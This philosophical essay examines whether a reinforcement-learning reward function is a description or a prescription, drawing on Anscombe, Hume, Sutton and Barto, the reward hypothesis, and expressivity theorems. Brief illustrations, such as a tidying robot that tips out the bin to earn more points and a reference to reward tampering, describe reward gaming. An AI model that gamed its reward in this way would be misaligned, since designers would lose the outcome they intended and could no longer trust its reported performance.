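# Is a Reward Function a Description or a Prescription? The Normative Status of Reward in Reinforcement Learning

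## Descriptions, prescriptions and what a reward function is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number, called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. The rule that assigns the reward is the reward function. Engineers have used the method for robots, the board game Go and language models. Textbooks commonly present the reward function as a statement of the agent's goal.

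Researchers have paid less attention to what kind of statement a reward function is. The organisers of *The First Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium*, held at UMass Amherst in May 2026, included the interpretation of "reward" among the field's underexamined foundational commitments. The question is also practical. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) describes a trend among researchers who want machines to behave morally. These researchers treat moral good and evil as further goals for the user to specify, and write them into the reward function. This approach assumes that a reward function can express a requirement, rather than only record or cause behaviour.

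### The shopper and the detective

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave the standard illustration of the difference in her 1957 book *Intention*. A man goes shopping with a list that his wife has written, and a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in the basket. If both men do their jobs, the two lists contain the same words. If both lists include bananas but the basket has none, the shopper should fetch some, whereas the detective should cross them out. *Against representations with two directions of fit* quotes Anscombe as saying that, with the shopping list, "the mistake is not in the list but in the man's performance", whereas with the detective's list the mistake is in the record.

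So the kind of list depends on whether the list or the basket has to change when they disagree, not on the words on the paper. Philosophers call this the direction of fit, a label that Anscombe did not use and that John Searle and others developed in the 1970s. It also applies to mental states. On the usual view, as Lauria and Deonna (2017) explain in their *Introduction* to *The Nature of Desire*, a belief has to match how things are, whereas with a desire it is things that have to match what the person wants.

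They also call direction of fit a metaphor, and philosophers disagree about what it means literally. On a normative reading, the direction of fit depends on which side ought to change. On a dispositional reading, which Michael Smith defended, it depends on which side tends to change. A robot in training tends to change its behaviour until the rewards go up, so on the dispositional reading its reward function partly resembles a shopping list. On the normative reading, this tendency doesn't support the comparison, because nobody has yet shown that the robot's earlier behaviour was a mistake.

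*Against representations with two directions of fit* argues that one thing cannot be both a record and an instruction, at least towards the same content. Suppose bananas are on a shopping list but not in the basket. If the list and the basket each had to change to match the other, the bananas would come off the list and go into the basket, so the two would again fail to match, and so on without end. The argument still allows the same words to be an instruction for one person and a record for another, or to be a record of one thing and an instruction about something else.

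### "Is", "ought" and decision theory

David Hume observed in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that moral writers move from sentences with "is" to sentences with "ought" without explaining the step. He is usually read as saying that purely descriptive premises never entail a prescriptive conclusion. For example, the fact that a program awards a point for dropping a can in the bin does not entail that the robot should drop the can in the bin. That conclusion needs another premise, such as that the robot should earn points. The result is an instrumental ought, which says what an agent should do given a goal and leaves open whether the goal is worth having.

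Decision theorists make a finer division. In *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making* (1988), Bell, Raiffa and Tversky separated how people do make decisions (descriptive), how "rational" people should make them (normative), and how to help people who fall short of rationality but aspire to it (prescriptive). Below, "prescriptive" covers both their ideal standards and their practical advice. A descriptive claim is about how things are, and is wrong if it doesn't match the facts. A prescriptive claim is about what should be done, so a mismatch between the claim and people's behaviour is a fault in the behaviour.

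Reinforcement learning as a whole is both descriptive and prescriptive. Haas's *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, calls the methods roughly normative because they characterise optimal ways of learning from an environment. The same mathematics also predicts what animals do. In the 1990s neuroscientists found that a reinforcement learning algorithm closely describes the firing of dopamine neurons, which respond when things turn out better or worse than expected. The status of the theory therefore does not settle whether any given reward function is a description or a prescription.

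### The formalism

A robot that tidies an office might get one point for each piece of rubbish it drops in a bin. The standard model for this kind of problem is the Markov decision process, which Murphy (2025) sets out in full in *Reinforcement Learning*. At each time step t, the robot is in a state sₜ, which contains everything that affects what can happen next, including where the robot stands, what its gripper holds and where the rubbish lies. The robot takes an action aₜ, such as rolling forward or opening the gripper. The environment then moves to a new state sₜ₊₁, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and action. The policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s.

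The reward function R assigns a number to each step, given the state, the action and the state that results. For the robot:

R(s, a, s′) = 1 if the step puts a piece of rubbish in a bin, and 0 otherwise.

Designers can also use negative numbers as penalties. The reward at step t is rₜ. When a robot clears a floor, most steps give no reward until the gripper opens over a bin. The quantity to maximise is therefore the return, rather than the reward of a single step. The return is the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

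Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

In Murphy's example, with the discount factor γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that takes 15 steps to reach contributes 0.86, and one that takes 17 steps contributes 0.84. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts. One can also read 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step.

The choice of discount, γ, can change which behaviour is best even when R stays the same. Suppose the robot has time for only one of two jobs. It can drop a nearby wrapper in the bin two steps from now, or fetch two cans from the kitchen and drop them in the bin five and six steps from now. With γ at 0.9, the wrapper is worth 0.81 and the cans 0.59 + 0.53 = 1.12, so fetching the cans is better. The wrapper becomes the better choice with γ at 0.5, because it is worth 0.25 and the cans only about 0.05. R alone therefore does not convey everything the designer wants to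 convey. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes a setup in which the designer gives the agent rewards and discounts as separate inputs.

The value function gives the return that an agent can expect from a state onwards if it follows policy π, with E standing for the average over everything that chance might do:

Vπ(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, π]

Reward and value often differ. Carrying a can across the office earns no points, but it has high value because it leads to earning one later. In Haas's example, drinking coffee is rewarding, while grinding the beans is valuable but not itself rewarding. An optimal policy maximizes expected return from the starting state.

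An agent seldom knows these values in advance, so a learning algorithm estimates them from experience. In temporal-difference learning, one common method, the algorithm compares its old estimate for a state with the reward that has just arrived plus the discounted estimate for the next state, and moves the old estimate part of the way:

V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + α[rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)]

Here α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the estimate for "at the bin with a can in the gripper" is 0.4. The robot drops the can, receives one point, and the episode ends. The error is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so with α at 0.1 the new estimate is 0.46. Other algorithms adjust the policy directly. Murphy's general form covers both kinds of algorithm: θₜ = A(θₜ₋₁, aₜ, sₜ, rₜ), where θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, A for the learning algorithm, and rₜ for the reward, which is one of the inputs to the update.

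None of these formulas contains the word "should", but the prose around them is more ambiguous. Murphy writes that the "goal of the agent is to choose a policy" that maximises expected reward, which could be read as a definition of the problem, a prediction about trained agents, or an instruction to whoever builds the algorithm. The book also varies on where reward comes from. In the general picture, the agent computes rewards internally by comparing its state with a goal it holds, while in the Markov decision process the environment sends them out.

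### One robot, four candidates for its goal

The tidying robot's "goal" could mean the designer's intention, the reward function or the reward signal. The designer intends a clean floor, but the reward function as written gives a point for each piece of rubbish that goes into a bin. A robot that tips the bin out and refills it therefore earns more points than one that cleans the room once. The reward signal is the number that reaches the learning algorithm. If a sensor in the bin's lid produces that number and the sensor jams, the points may stop, or never stop, even though nobody has changed the reward function.

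The learned goal is whatever the trained robot in fact steers towards, so far as it steers towards anything. If all the rubbish in training happened to be drinks cans, the robot may end up collecting cans and ignoring paper, even though its training score would have been perfect. *Utility ≠ Reward* makes the general point that a system optimised for some quantity does not necessarily pursue that quantity. A bottle cap is the product of much optimisation but pursues nothing, and humans pursue many things other than what natural selection optimised them for.

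Several authors have drawn parts of this division under other names. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the intended reward, the implemented reward function and the reward the agent observes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) has a designer with preferences r∗ and an agent that optimises an approximation of them, r̂. *Key Concepts in AI Safety: Specification in Machine Learning*, from Georgetown University's CSET, lists the task the designer wants done, the proxy objective the designer specifies, and what the system does.

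| | For the rubbish robot | Related terms |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's intention | A clean floor | Intended reward (Everitt and colleagues); r∗ (*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*) |
| Reward function as written | One point per piece dropped in a bin | Implemented reward function (Everitt and colleagues); r̂ (*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*); proxy objective (CSET) |
| Reward signal as delivered | The output of the sensor in the lid | Observed reward (Everitt and colleagues) |
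| Learned goal | Perhaps cans in bins | What the system is optimising for, if anything (*Utility ≠ Reward*) |

The terms do not correspond exactly. A system's behaviour is only evidence of its learned goal, since a robot that seeks cans and a robot that seeks all rubbish behave alike in a room that contains only cans. Writing the designer's intention as r∗ also assumes that the intention has the form of a reward function, which is disputed.

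### Who is using the function

With these things apart, the question of whether reward is descriptive or prescriptive turns out to have different answers for different users.

The designer uses the reward function like the shopping list, as a standard for the robot's behaviour. If the robot leaves rubbish on the floor when it could have binned it, the behaviour is at fault, and the designer trains the robot further. But the designer also checks the function against the intention behind it. If the function rewards the robot for tipping out the bin, the designer rewrites the function and keeps the intention. In that check the function works like the detective's record, because it is treated as a description of what the designer wants, in this case an inaccurate one. The two roles are compatible because the function is compared with behaviour in one and with intention in the other. The shopper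 must likewise follow his list, but the list can be wrong about what his wife wants if she forgot to include the milk.

An outside observer who watches the finished robot to work out what it is pursuing is only describing it. Inverse reinforcement learning automates this task by inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. If the inferred function assigns one point to a newspaper and the robot passes it by, the observer corrects the function. It would be odd to blame the robot, since the function is only a hypothesis about it.

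The learning algorithm is different again, because it updates the parameters using whatever number it receives, without checking that number against anything, so no reward counts as a mismatch. If the jammed sensor sends a 1 for an empty gripper, the algorithm makes the same update as it would if the gripper held a can. People who call that 1 false or undeserved are comparing it with the function as written or with the intention, and neither is an input to the update.

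For the agent itself, whether R is a description or a prescription depends on how the agent works. A planning agent might contain a copy of R, predict the results of its possible actions and pick the plan that scores highest. Inside such an agent, R acts as a desire, because the agent changes the world to raise the score without changing how the score is defined. Its value estimates act as beliefs, because the algorithm corrects them to fit the rewards received, as it did when the estimate was 0.4 and the reward was 1. Many trained policies, though, only map states to actions, and nothing in the formalism requires them to represent R. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* draws a related distinction between cases where the agent that maximises reward also holds the preferences behind it and cases, more usual in practice, where a designer holds the preferences and a separate agent does the learning.

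### Target states and success metrics

The word "goal" is also ambiguous. *Two Notions of a Goal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes target states, the states of the world that an agent's actions aim at, from success metrics, the magnitudes an agent uses to represent how valuable a state is. A can in the bin is a target state for the robot, and points could be its success metric. According to the post, an agent typically comes to pursue target states as a result of optimising for a metric.

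The distinction between a target state and a success metric differs from the one between ends and means, because wanting the can in the bin for its own sake and wanting it as a step towards a clean office both involve target states. In the post, "success" means success from the agent's own perspective, so a score that the designer keeps is not automatically the agent's metric. Target and metric are closest in what Murphy calls goal-conditioned problems, where the reward is 1 if the current state is the goal state g and 0 otherwise, so anyone who knows the target can write down the metric. The step from one to the other is less direct for the rubbish robot, because "one point per piece" doesn't specify a state in which the job is finished.

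The distinction also shows how two people can agree on every fact about the robot and still disagree about whether reward is "the goal". If training stops and its parameters stay fixed, the robot can keep putting cans in bins without receiving any more rewards. Someone who uses "goal" to mean target states will say the goal is to have the cans in the bins, while someone who means the success metric will point to the scores that shaped the robot's behavior. The second person will have to explain how those scores are still relevant to the robot now that nobody is recording them.

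Four views of reward have developed in response to these questions. Some are compatible because they often concern different users of the same function.

- Reward states the designer's purpose: researchers design it, as Haas puts the common understanding, to communicate what they want the agent to achieve, and the "reward hypothesis" adds that any goal can take this form.
- Reward describes an agent's behaviour: the right function is the one that best accounts for what the agent does.
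- Reward is only a cause of learning: it changes the agent's parameters, and any goal that results is a further fact that one has to discover by looking at the agent.
- Reward is evidence about a goal that nobody wrote down: the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx defended a version of this for humans and other natural agents at the UMass Amherst symposium, comparing reward signals with perceptual signals, which indicate a property without constituting it.

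## The view that reward states the designer's purpose

The standard textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, treats reward as a message from the designer. Its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* calls the reward signal "your way of communicating to the agent what you want achieved". The designer should not use reward to specify how to achieve it. A chess program, for example, should get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. If the designer also rewards it for taking pieces, it may learn to take pieces and lose the game.

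Their other examples follow the same advice. A robot in a maze gets −1 for every step until it escapes, so its return is minus the number of steps, and the shortest route has the highest return. A robot that collects drinks cans gets 1 per can and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. One rescue therefore cancels out three cans, so, leaving discounting aside, a robot that can collect four extra cans for each rescue gets more reward by letting its battery run flat. Whoever chose −3 has decided that this trade is worthwhile, perhaps without noticing.

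Used this way, the reward function plays the role of Anscombe's shopping list. Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward outside the agent, even when the hardware for it is inside the robot's body, because reward defines the task and so the agent must not be able to change it at will. They also want the designer to check the reward function, and call it critical that rewards "truly indicate what we want accomplished". This advice relies on the factual claim that the agent "always learns to maximize its reward".

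In practice, designers often reward steps along the way, because a robot that earns nothing until its first can lands in the bin may take very long to learn anything. Abel, Dabney and colleagues, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), distinguish two roles of reward: defining the task and supplying "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn it. Andrew Ng and colleagues worked out in 1999 how to add bread crumbs without changing the task. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, illustrate the result with a marathon runner. If she rewards herself for beating yesterday's time and ignores her slower days, her best policy is to slow down and speed up over and over. To prevent this, she must also penalise the slower days. The general method is to give every state s a number Φ(s) and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a long run the additions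 cancel out, apart from a term fixed by the starting state, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

### The reward hypothesis

According to Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, Sutton put forward a much more general claim, the reward hypothesis, in 2004. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives at each step.

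That wording implies several commitments. Because each reward is one number, the designer of a delivery robot has to measure speed, safety and battery use on a single scale. Because the agent maximises average reward over chance outcomes, a certain 5 points is as good as an even chance of 10 points or nothing. And because rewards add up, each can earns a can-collecting robot the same reward whatever the robot did earlier, unless the state records that history.

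Abel and Ho compare reward to syntax, the form of a sentence as opposed to its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing in isolation. It is part of a notation for expressing a preference between policies. Two different reward functions can therefore mean the same thing, just as "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" do. For example, doubling every reward leaves the preference unchanged, and so does adding Ng's shaping rewards.

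In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) defend a different hypothesis with a similar name. They propose that maximising reward in a rich environment is enough to produce intelligence, including perception, language and social skill. For example, to maximise cleanliness, a kitchen robot would have to tell clean plates from dirty ones, remember where things are kept and persuade young children to make less mess. Their main evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss and discovered new opening sequences.

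Silver and colleagues argue that almost any reward might be enough to produce intelligence. An agent that earned +1 for each round pebble might learn to understand tides, persuade people to help and found a pebble-collecting corporation. This argument works even if nobody wants pebbles, so it doesn't depend on the view that reward states the designer's purpose. But it does make stating the purpose badly more serious, because the agent would be just as capable as if the purpose had been stated well. Silver and colleagues also define a reward as a measurement of progress towards a goal. This is closer to the detective's record than to the shopping list, because if the reward rises without progress towards the goal, the error is in the measurement.

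### Five conditions on a purpose

Whether rewards can express every goal depends on what counts as a goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Michael Bowling and three co-authors, defines a goal as a preference relation between histories, or between gambles over histories. A history is a finite sequence of observations and actions, such as everything the rubbish robot saw and did in one afternoon. The goal does not refer to any particular office. The designer prefers one policy to another if, from some time onwards, she always prefers the histories it produces. A reward function expresses her goal if it ranks every pair of policies as she does.

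In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that preferences can be represented by the expected value of a number if and only if they satisfy four axioms.

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent. She must have a view on whether a clean floor and a broken vase are better than a dirty floor and an intact vase.
- Transitivity: her preferences don't run in circles. If she ranks a clean kitchen above a clean hallway and a clean hallway above a clean office, she ranks the kitchen above the office.
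- Independence: mixing the same alternative into both sides of a comparison doesn't change it. If she prefers a clean kitchen to a clean hallway, she also prefers a coin toss between a clean kitchen and nothing to the same toss between a clean hallway and nothing, however the coin is weighted.
- Continuity: every middling outcome has a break-even gamble. A dirty office is worse than a clean one and better than one on fire, so there must be some mixture of "clean" and "on fire" that she finds exactly as good as "dirty". Someone who would accept no risk of fire at all for the sake of a clean floor violates this axiom.

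Preferences that satisfy all four have a utility function u, and the designer prefers whichever gamble has the higher average utility. After each step, she can give the robot a reward equal to how much that step raised the utility of the history so far, and these rewards will add up to the right total. But calculating each reward may require a complete memory of the past, whereas the usual kind of reward, called a Markov reward, depends only on the most recent step.

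Bowling and his co-authors therefore add a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Suppose the same step t, say crossing the corridor, could come before either of two continuations, A and B. The axiom requires that putting t first multiplies the strength of the preference between A and B by a fixed factor γ(t), somewhere from 0 to 1. Gambles make it possible to state this without numbers for the outcomes. When γ(t) is 1, the axiom becomes:

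½(t, then A) + ½B ~ ½(t, then B) + ½A

The sign ~ means indifference. Let A be cleaning the kitchen and B cleaning the hallway. A coin toss decides which job the designer gets, and the walk down the corridor will delay one of the two. The axiom requires her to be indifferent to which job the walk delays, even if she much prefers a clean kitchen. Since γ(t) is never negative, an opening step can weaken or remove a preference but cannot reverse it. So a designer who wants the robot to collect cans after paper, and paper after cans, violates the axiom.

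The reward function follows in a few lines. In terms of utility, the general form of the axiom is

u(t, then A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t, then B) + γ(t)u(A)

and rearranging gives

u(t, then A) − γ(t)u(A) = u(t, then B) − γ(t)u(B).

The quantity on each side is the same whatever comes after t, so it is a property of t alone. Call it r(t). For any continuation h, then,

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

which is the discounted return again, now with a discount that may vary from step to step. The theorem holds in both directions: a preference satisfies the five axioms if and only if such an r and γ exist. The discount comes out of the preference too. When the rubbish robot had to choose between a nearby wrapper and two distant cans, the answer depended on γ, and on this account γ is part of what the designer wants.

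*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* gives a second version of its theorem for cases where the preferences belong to a designer rather than to the learning agent. The designer's preferences are about her own stream of observations, which may include things the agent doesn't see, such as rubbish that a robot pushed under a desk. The same five axioms apply to her preferences. She multiplies the rewards by the discounts before sending them, so the agent only has to add them up. This version fits the prescriptive view best, since one party sets the standard for another's behaviour. It also means that the agent's rewards may depend on differences it cannot observe.

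The paper stresses that its result is conditional and neither affirms nor refutes the reward hypothesis. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, among others, showed that people's choices depart from von Neumann and Morgenstern's rational model. The paper replies that expressing a goal is different from how people behave in pursuit of it. In Bell, Raiffa and Tversky's terms, the axioms are normative. A designer whose wishes violate one of them has to revise those wishes before any Markov reward can express them, and may end up expressing something she did not want.

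### Tasks that no reward function captures

Abel and colleagues asked a similar question two years earlier, starting from behaviour. In their thought experiment, Alice has a task in mind for Bob, a learning agent who maximises whatever reward he gets. Abel and colleagues separate what the task is from how Alice can express it to Bob, and treat reward as a way to express it.

They consider three things Alice might have in mind. She might have a set of acceptable policies, such as "clean the kitchen first or the office first, but nothing else". She might have an ordering of policies, with some great, some good and some to avoid at all costs. Or she might have an ordering of trajectories, the sequences of states and actions Bob could go through, for instance if she wants him to reach a goal safely in under thirty steps. A reward function captures a set of acceptable policies if all of them are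 optimal from the starting state and every other policy is worse. It captures an ordering of policies if their values follow that order, and an ordering of trajectories if their returns do.

Any single policy is easy to capture, at least in the states it visits, by giving a reward of 1 for the action it prescribes and 0 for all others. But Abel and colleagues proved that each of the three kinds of task includes cases that no Markov reward captures. One is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where Bob can move in any of the four directions as long as he sticks to it.

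A smaller case is enough for a proof. Suppose the robot alternates between the kitchen and the office regardless of its actions, and collects either paper or cans in each room. Alice wants the two kinds of rubbish kept apart, so the robot should collect paper in one room and cans in the other, but she doesn't mind which is collected where. If we name the kitchen first, the acceptable policies are paper–cans and cans–paper, and the unacceptable ones are paper–paper and cans–cans.

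Let the rewards in the kitchen be k₁ for paper and k₂ for cans, and in the office f₁ for paper and f₂ for cans. Starting in the kitchen, a policy that earns k there and f in the office has the value

V = k + γf + γ²k + γ³f + … = (k + γf) / (1 − γ²)

The values of the two acceptable policies add up to (k₁ + k₂ + γf₁ + γf₂) / (1 − γ²). The values of the two unacceptable policies have the same total, because between them they use the same four rewards. If a reward function makes both acceptable policies optimal, this total is twice the maximum value. Neither unacceptable policy can exceed the maximum, so both must reach it and are therefore optimal too.

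This is because, in any Markov decision process, whether an action is optimal in one state doesn't depend on what the agent does in the others, so any combination of optimal actions is an optimal policy. If paper–cans is optimal, then paper is an optimal choice in the kitchen and cans in the office. If cans–paper is also optimal, then both choices are optimal in both rooms, so the robot can collect paper in both and still be following an optimal policy.

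Abel and colleagues also consider a looser standard, on which the acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each beats every unacceptable one. No reward function meets this standard for Alice's task, because her two acceptable policies have the same total value as the two unacceptable ones and so cannot both have higher values. If she objects only to cans–cans, she can meet the standard by giving a reward of 1 for paper and nothing for cans. Cans–cans then scores zero and the other three policies score more. But a robot that maximises reward will always collect paper in both rooms, even though she is indifferent between those three policies.

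Their other counterexample is less troubling. In it, Alice cares what Bob would do in a state he never reaches, and no reward can distinguish two policies that differ only there. On Bowling's account this hardly counts as a goal, because the two policies produce identical histories. The two-room task, by contrast, violates the fifth axiom, because the robot's choice in the kitchen reverses Alice's preference about the office.

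Tasks that no reward function can express are not rare. Abel and colleagues tested small environments, typically with four states and three actions. For each setting of these environments, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, and in nearly every setting, some of the sets could not be expressed by any reward function. The share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Some tasks remain inexpressible even if the designer can also choose the discount or how the environment responds to actions.

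An efficient algorithm can decide whether a given task has a reward function, and construct one if it does. One test used a well-known grid world with a flag to reach and a fire to avoid, where the agent slips sideways 35% of the time. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Next to the fire, the agent had to steer in a safe direction and wait for a slip to carry it forward. With the constructed reward, a standard learning algorithm quickly found one of these policies. With the usual +1 for the flag and −1 for the fire, which most designers would probably have chosen, it settled on slightly different behaviour.

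A further theorem shows that a reward function cannot always state a purpose independently of the environment. For some tasks, a reward function exists in each of two environments but no single one works in both, so Alice needs to know where Bob will be working. Bowling's goals avoid this problem because they are preferences over histories, which the same reward expresses in any environment. But under this definition, "act differently in the two rooms" no longer qualifies as a goal in its original form. Bowling and his co-authors defend the choice by arguing that if a goal is already a policy, little intelligence is needed except to carry it out.

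### Goals that resist a single number

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, call the reward hypothesis the third dogma of their field, though they concede that "dogma" hardly suits a hypothesis meant to organise people's thinking. They object that writing down a Markov reward forces the goal to obey all five axioms, and that completeness is a demanding requirement. Happiness and justice may be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. A walk on the beach and a breakfast may be incommensurable because they have no common unit of measurement. Following the philosopher Ruth Chang, they point out that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass.

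Incomparability is easy to confuse with indifference. If a designer is indifferent between a just outcome and a happy one, she should prefer the happy one once it is made slightly happier. If she still prefers neither, she was not indifferent but found the two incomparable. A reward function cannot represent incomparability, because either two returns are equal or one is higher.

A defender can answer that the robot will do something in any case, so somebody has to settle the matter. That is a good reason to use a reward function as an instruction, but it is less convincing as a defence of the hypothesis, since a designer who picks a number because she has to pick one is specifying more than her purpose contained. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan don't propose abandoning reward. They want designers to know what they lose by using it, and to stay open to other ways of describing goals.

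Researchers have developed three main ways to let designers express more. One is to add information to the state. If the robot's state includes the kind of rubbish it collected last, Alice can give a reward of 1 whenever the next kind is different, which solves the two-room problem. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* (2022), Abel and colleagues suggest using their algorithm to detect when a state description lacks information the task requires. Reward machines, small programs that track what has happened so far, supply the missing memory systematically. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends them to noisy rewards, which the original version could not represent.

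Memory also helps with some attitudes to risk. Suppose the robot receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses between a further 0 and a further 1. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the number it did not receive makes the total 1 every time. A designer who subtracts more than twice the variance from the mean prefers the second policy, which the robot can follow only if it remembers the first number. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) generalises the idea by adding a running total to the state, which allows goals such as keeping a quantity within a range.

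Silver and colleagues claim that a scalar reward can represent risk-averse utilities. If the state includes a running total, this is true for any attitude to risk that amounts to averaging some function of the final total. A variance penalty generally can't be expressed that way, so it also violates independence, and adding memory to the state doesn't fix this. Even when memory does help, the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length, so the designer must know which part of the past matters. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives axioms under which preferences that depend on the full history still have a step-by-step form, as a basis for compressing the history into a state.

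Another approach replaces the single reward number with a vector that has a separate entry for each objective. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) argue for this in *Scalar reward is not enough*, a reply to Silver and colleagues, who had written that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues respond that weighting misses some solutions altogether. Suppose three policies for a taxi score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on safety and speed. If the weights add up to 1, the balanced policy always scores 4 and one of the extreme policies scores at least 5, so a designer who wants the balanced policy can't get it by adjusting the weights.

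A scalar reward also cannot represent a strict priority, such as putting safety first and using speed only to break ties. Strict priorities violate the continuity axiom, and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops an axiomatic theory for them. Vector rewards are also more flexible. If fuel prices rise, a car that has learned about travel time, comfort, safety and fuel separately can switch at once to a policy that uses less fuel, whereas a car trained on a single combined reward has to learn again. But someone still has to supply the rule by which the car chooses, so a vector postpones the comparison between incomparable goods without making them comparable.

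The third option is to use a constraint, maximising one reward while keeping another within a limit. Suppose the rubbish robot may scuff the walls at most once a day on average. Working carefully, it bins 10 pieces a day with 1 scuff. Working fast, it bins 30 with 2 scuffs, which is over the limit, so the designer prefers careful work. Now suppose a coin flip decides each day whether the robot works or stays in its cupboard. Careful work then averages 5 pieces and half a scuff a day, while fast work averages 15 pieces and 1 scuff. Both are within the limit, so the designer now prefers fast work. Mixing each option with the same alternative has reversed the preference, which violates independence.

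This could be a reason to distrust either such limits or the axiom. Bowling and his co-authors hold that constrained problems of this kind don't always fit their notion of a goal. A building manager with a repair budget might reply that her goal is an ordinary one, and that the axioms describe only the goals that reward can handle. The two readings share the same mathematics but differ over whether "purpose" covers whatever people want or only what satisfies the axioms. The reward hypothesis is far more plausible on the narrower use. Abel and Ho lean towards the wider one, treating Markov reward as one of many languages for goals and listing constraints, strict priorities, risk-sensitive objectives and temporal logic as more expressive. Markov reward does make computation easy, which helps to explain why the field settled on it.

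### From expressing a purpose to training an agent

All these results concern what a reward function can express to an agent that maximises it. Abel and colleagues stipulate that Bob maximises his reward, and they explicitly set aside the effect of reward on learning. Bowling's theorem is likewise about ranking policies and doesn't show that training will find the best one. The premise that the agent learns to maximise its reward comes from the textbook, and nothing in the axioms supports it. Alexander Turner, an AI researcher, denies that reward represents a goal. The results also leave open whether a purpose has any moral authority once the designer has expressed it.

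Even if Alice satisfies all five axioms and writes down a reward function that expresses her preferences exactly, a robot trained only around drinks cans may still ignore paper.

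## The view that reward describes an agent's behaviour

Someone who watched that robot without knowing what Alice wanted would probably conclude that cans are worth a point to it and newspapers are worth nothing. On the descriptive view, a reward function is a compact hypothesis of this kind, closer to the detective's record than to the shopping list. A good one lets people predict or explain what an agent does. The view also applies to agents that nobody designed, such as a shopper or a worm.

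### Choices as evidence of preferences

Economists were inferring people's preferences from their choices long before anyone trained robots. This is the theory of revealed preference, which goes back to Paul Samuelson. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes how representation theorems, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, then turn preferences that satisfy certain axioms into a utility function. The axioms here describe how people choose, so if shoppers violate one, the economist has to revise the description, not the shoppers' preferences. Kahneman and Tversky's findings that people do violate them therefore count directly against this use of the theory.

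A choice also doesn't reveal a preference if the chooser failed to get what she wanted. A chess player who loses a winning position by mistake did not prefer to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, say that revealed preference is often an acceptable approximation, but warn that failing to reach a goal doesn't show a desire to fail.

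The philosopher Daniel Dennett extended the approach to anything whose behaviour it helps to predict. Someone playing against a chess computer could study its program, but it is usually easier to assume that the computer wants to win and work out what move it should make. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. On his account, a thing counts as having beliefs and desires only in relation to someone who is trying to explain or predict its behaviour. Even a thermostat qualifies, because assuming that it wants the room at 65 degrees helps predict what it will do.

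This could make goals look like a convenience for observers who don't know enough physics. Dennett replies, as the Lancaster University course page *The intentional stance* explains, that Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone would still miss objective patterns in human behaviour that can be seen only from the intentional stance. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, asks for more than successful prediction. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers exactly those cases. Saying that the animal wants food therefore groups together cases that have no shared chemical explanation. With a thermostat, one simple mechanism already covers all the behaviour that its supposed wants would explain.

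Researchers have tried to measure how much a goal helps predict a system's behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) takes a utility function and models how agents at every level of competence would behave if they were maximising it. A system counts as directed at the function to the extent that these models predict what it does. A system that reliably gets the worst possible score can also count, because the function predicts its behaviour just as well. In 2018, Laurent Orseau and colleagues instead calculated the probability that a system is better described as an "agent" than as a "device", though they tested the method only in small grid worlds, according to *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024).

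### Rewards for animals

Biologists have the same task but no designer to consult. A programmer sets the points in a video game, but an animal receives no external number for eating an apple. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, call this the reward paradox and conclude that an animal must work out rewards for itself. They suggest that its goals are set points, such as a level of hydration, and that a reward is a reduction in its distance from a set point. For a thirsty monkey in a laboratory, that reduction corresponds to the volume of water it receives, so a fixed reward per drop describes its behaviour well. This description fails once the monkey has drunk enough, but experimenters usually end the session before then.

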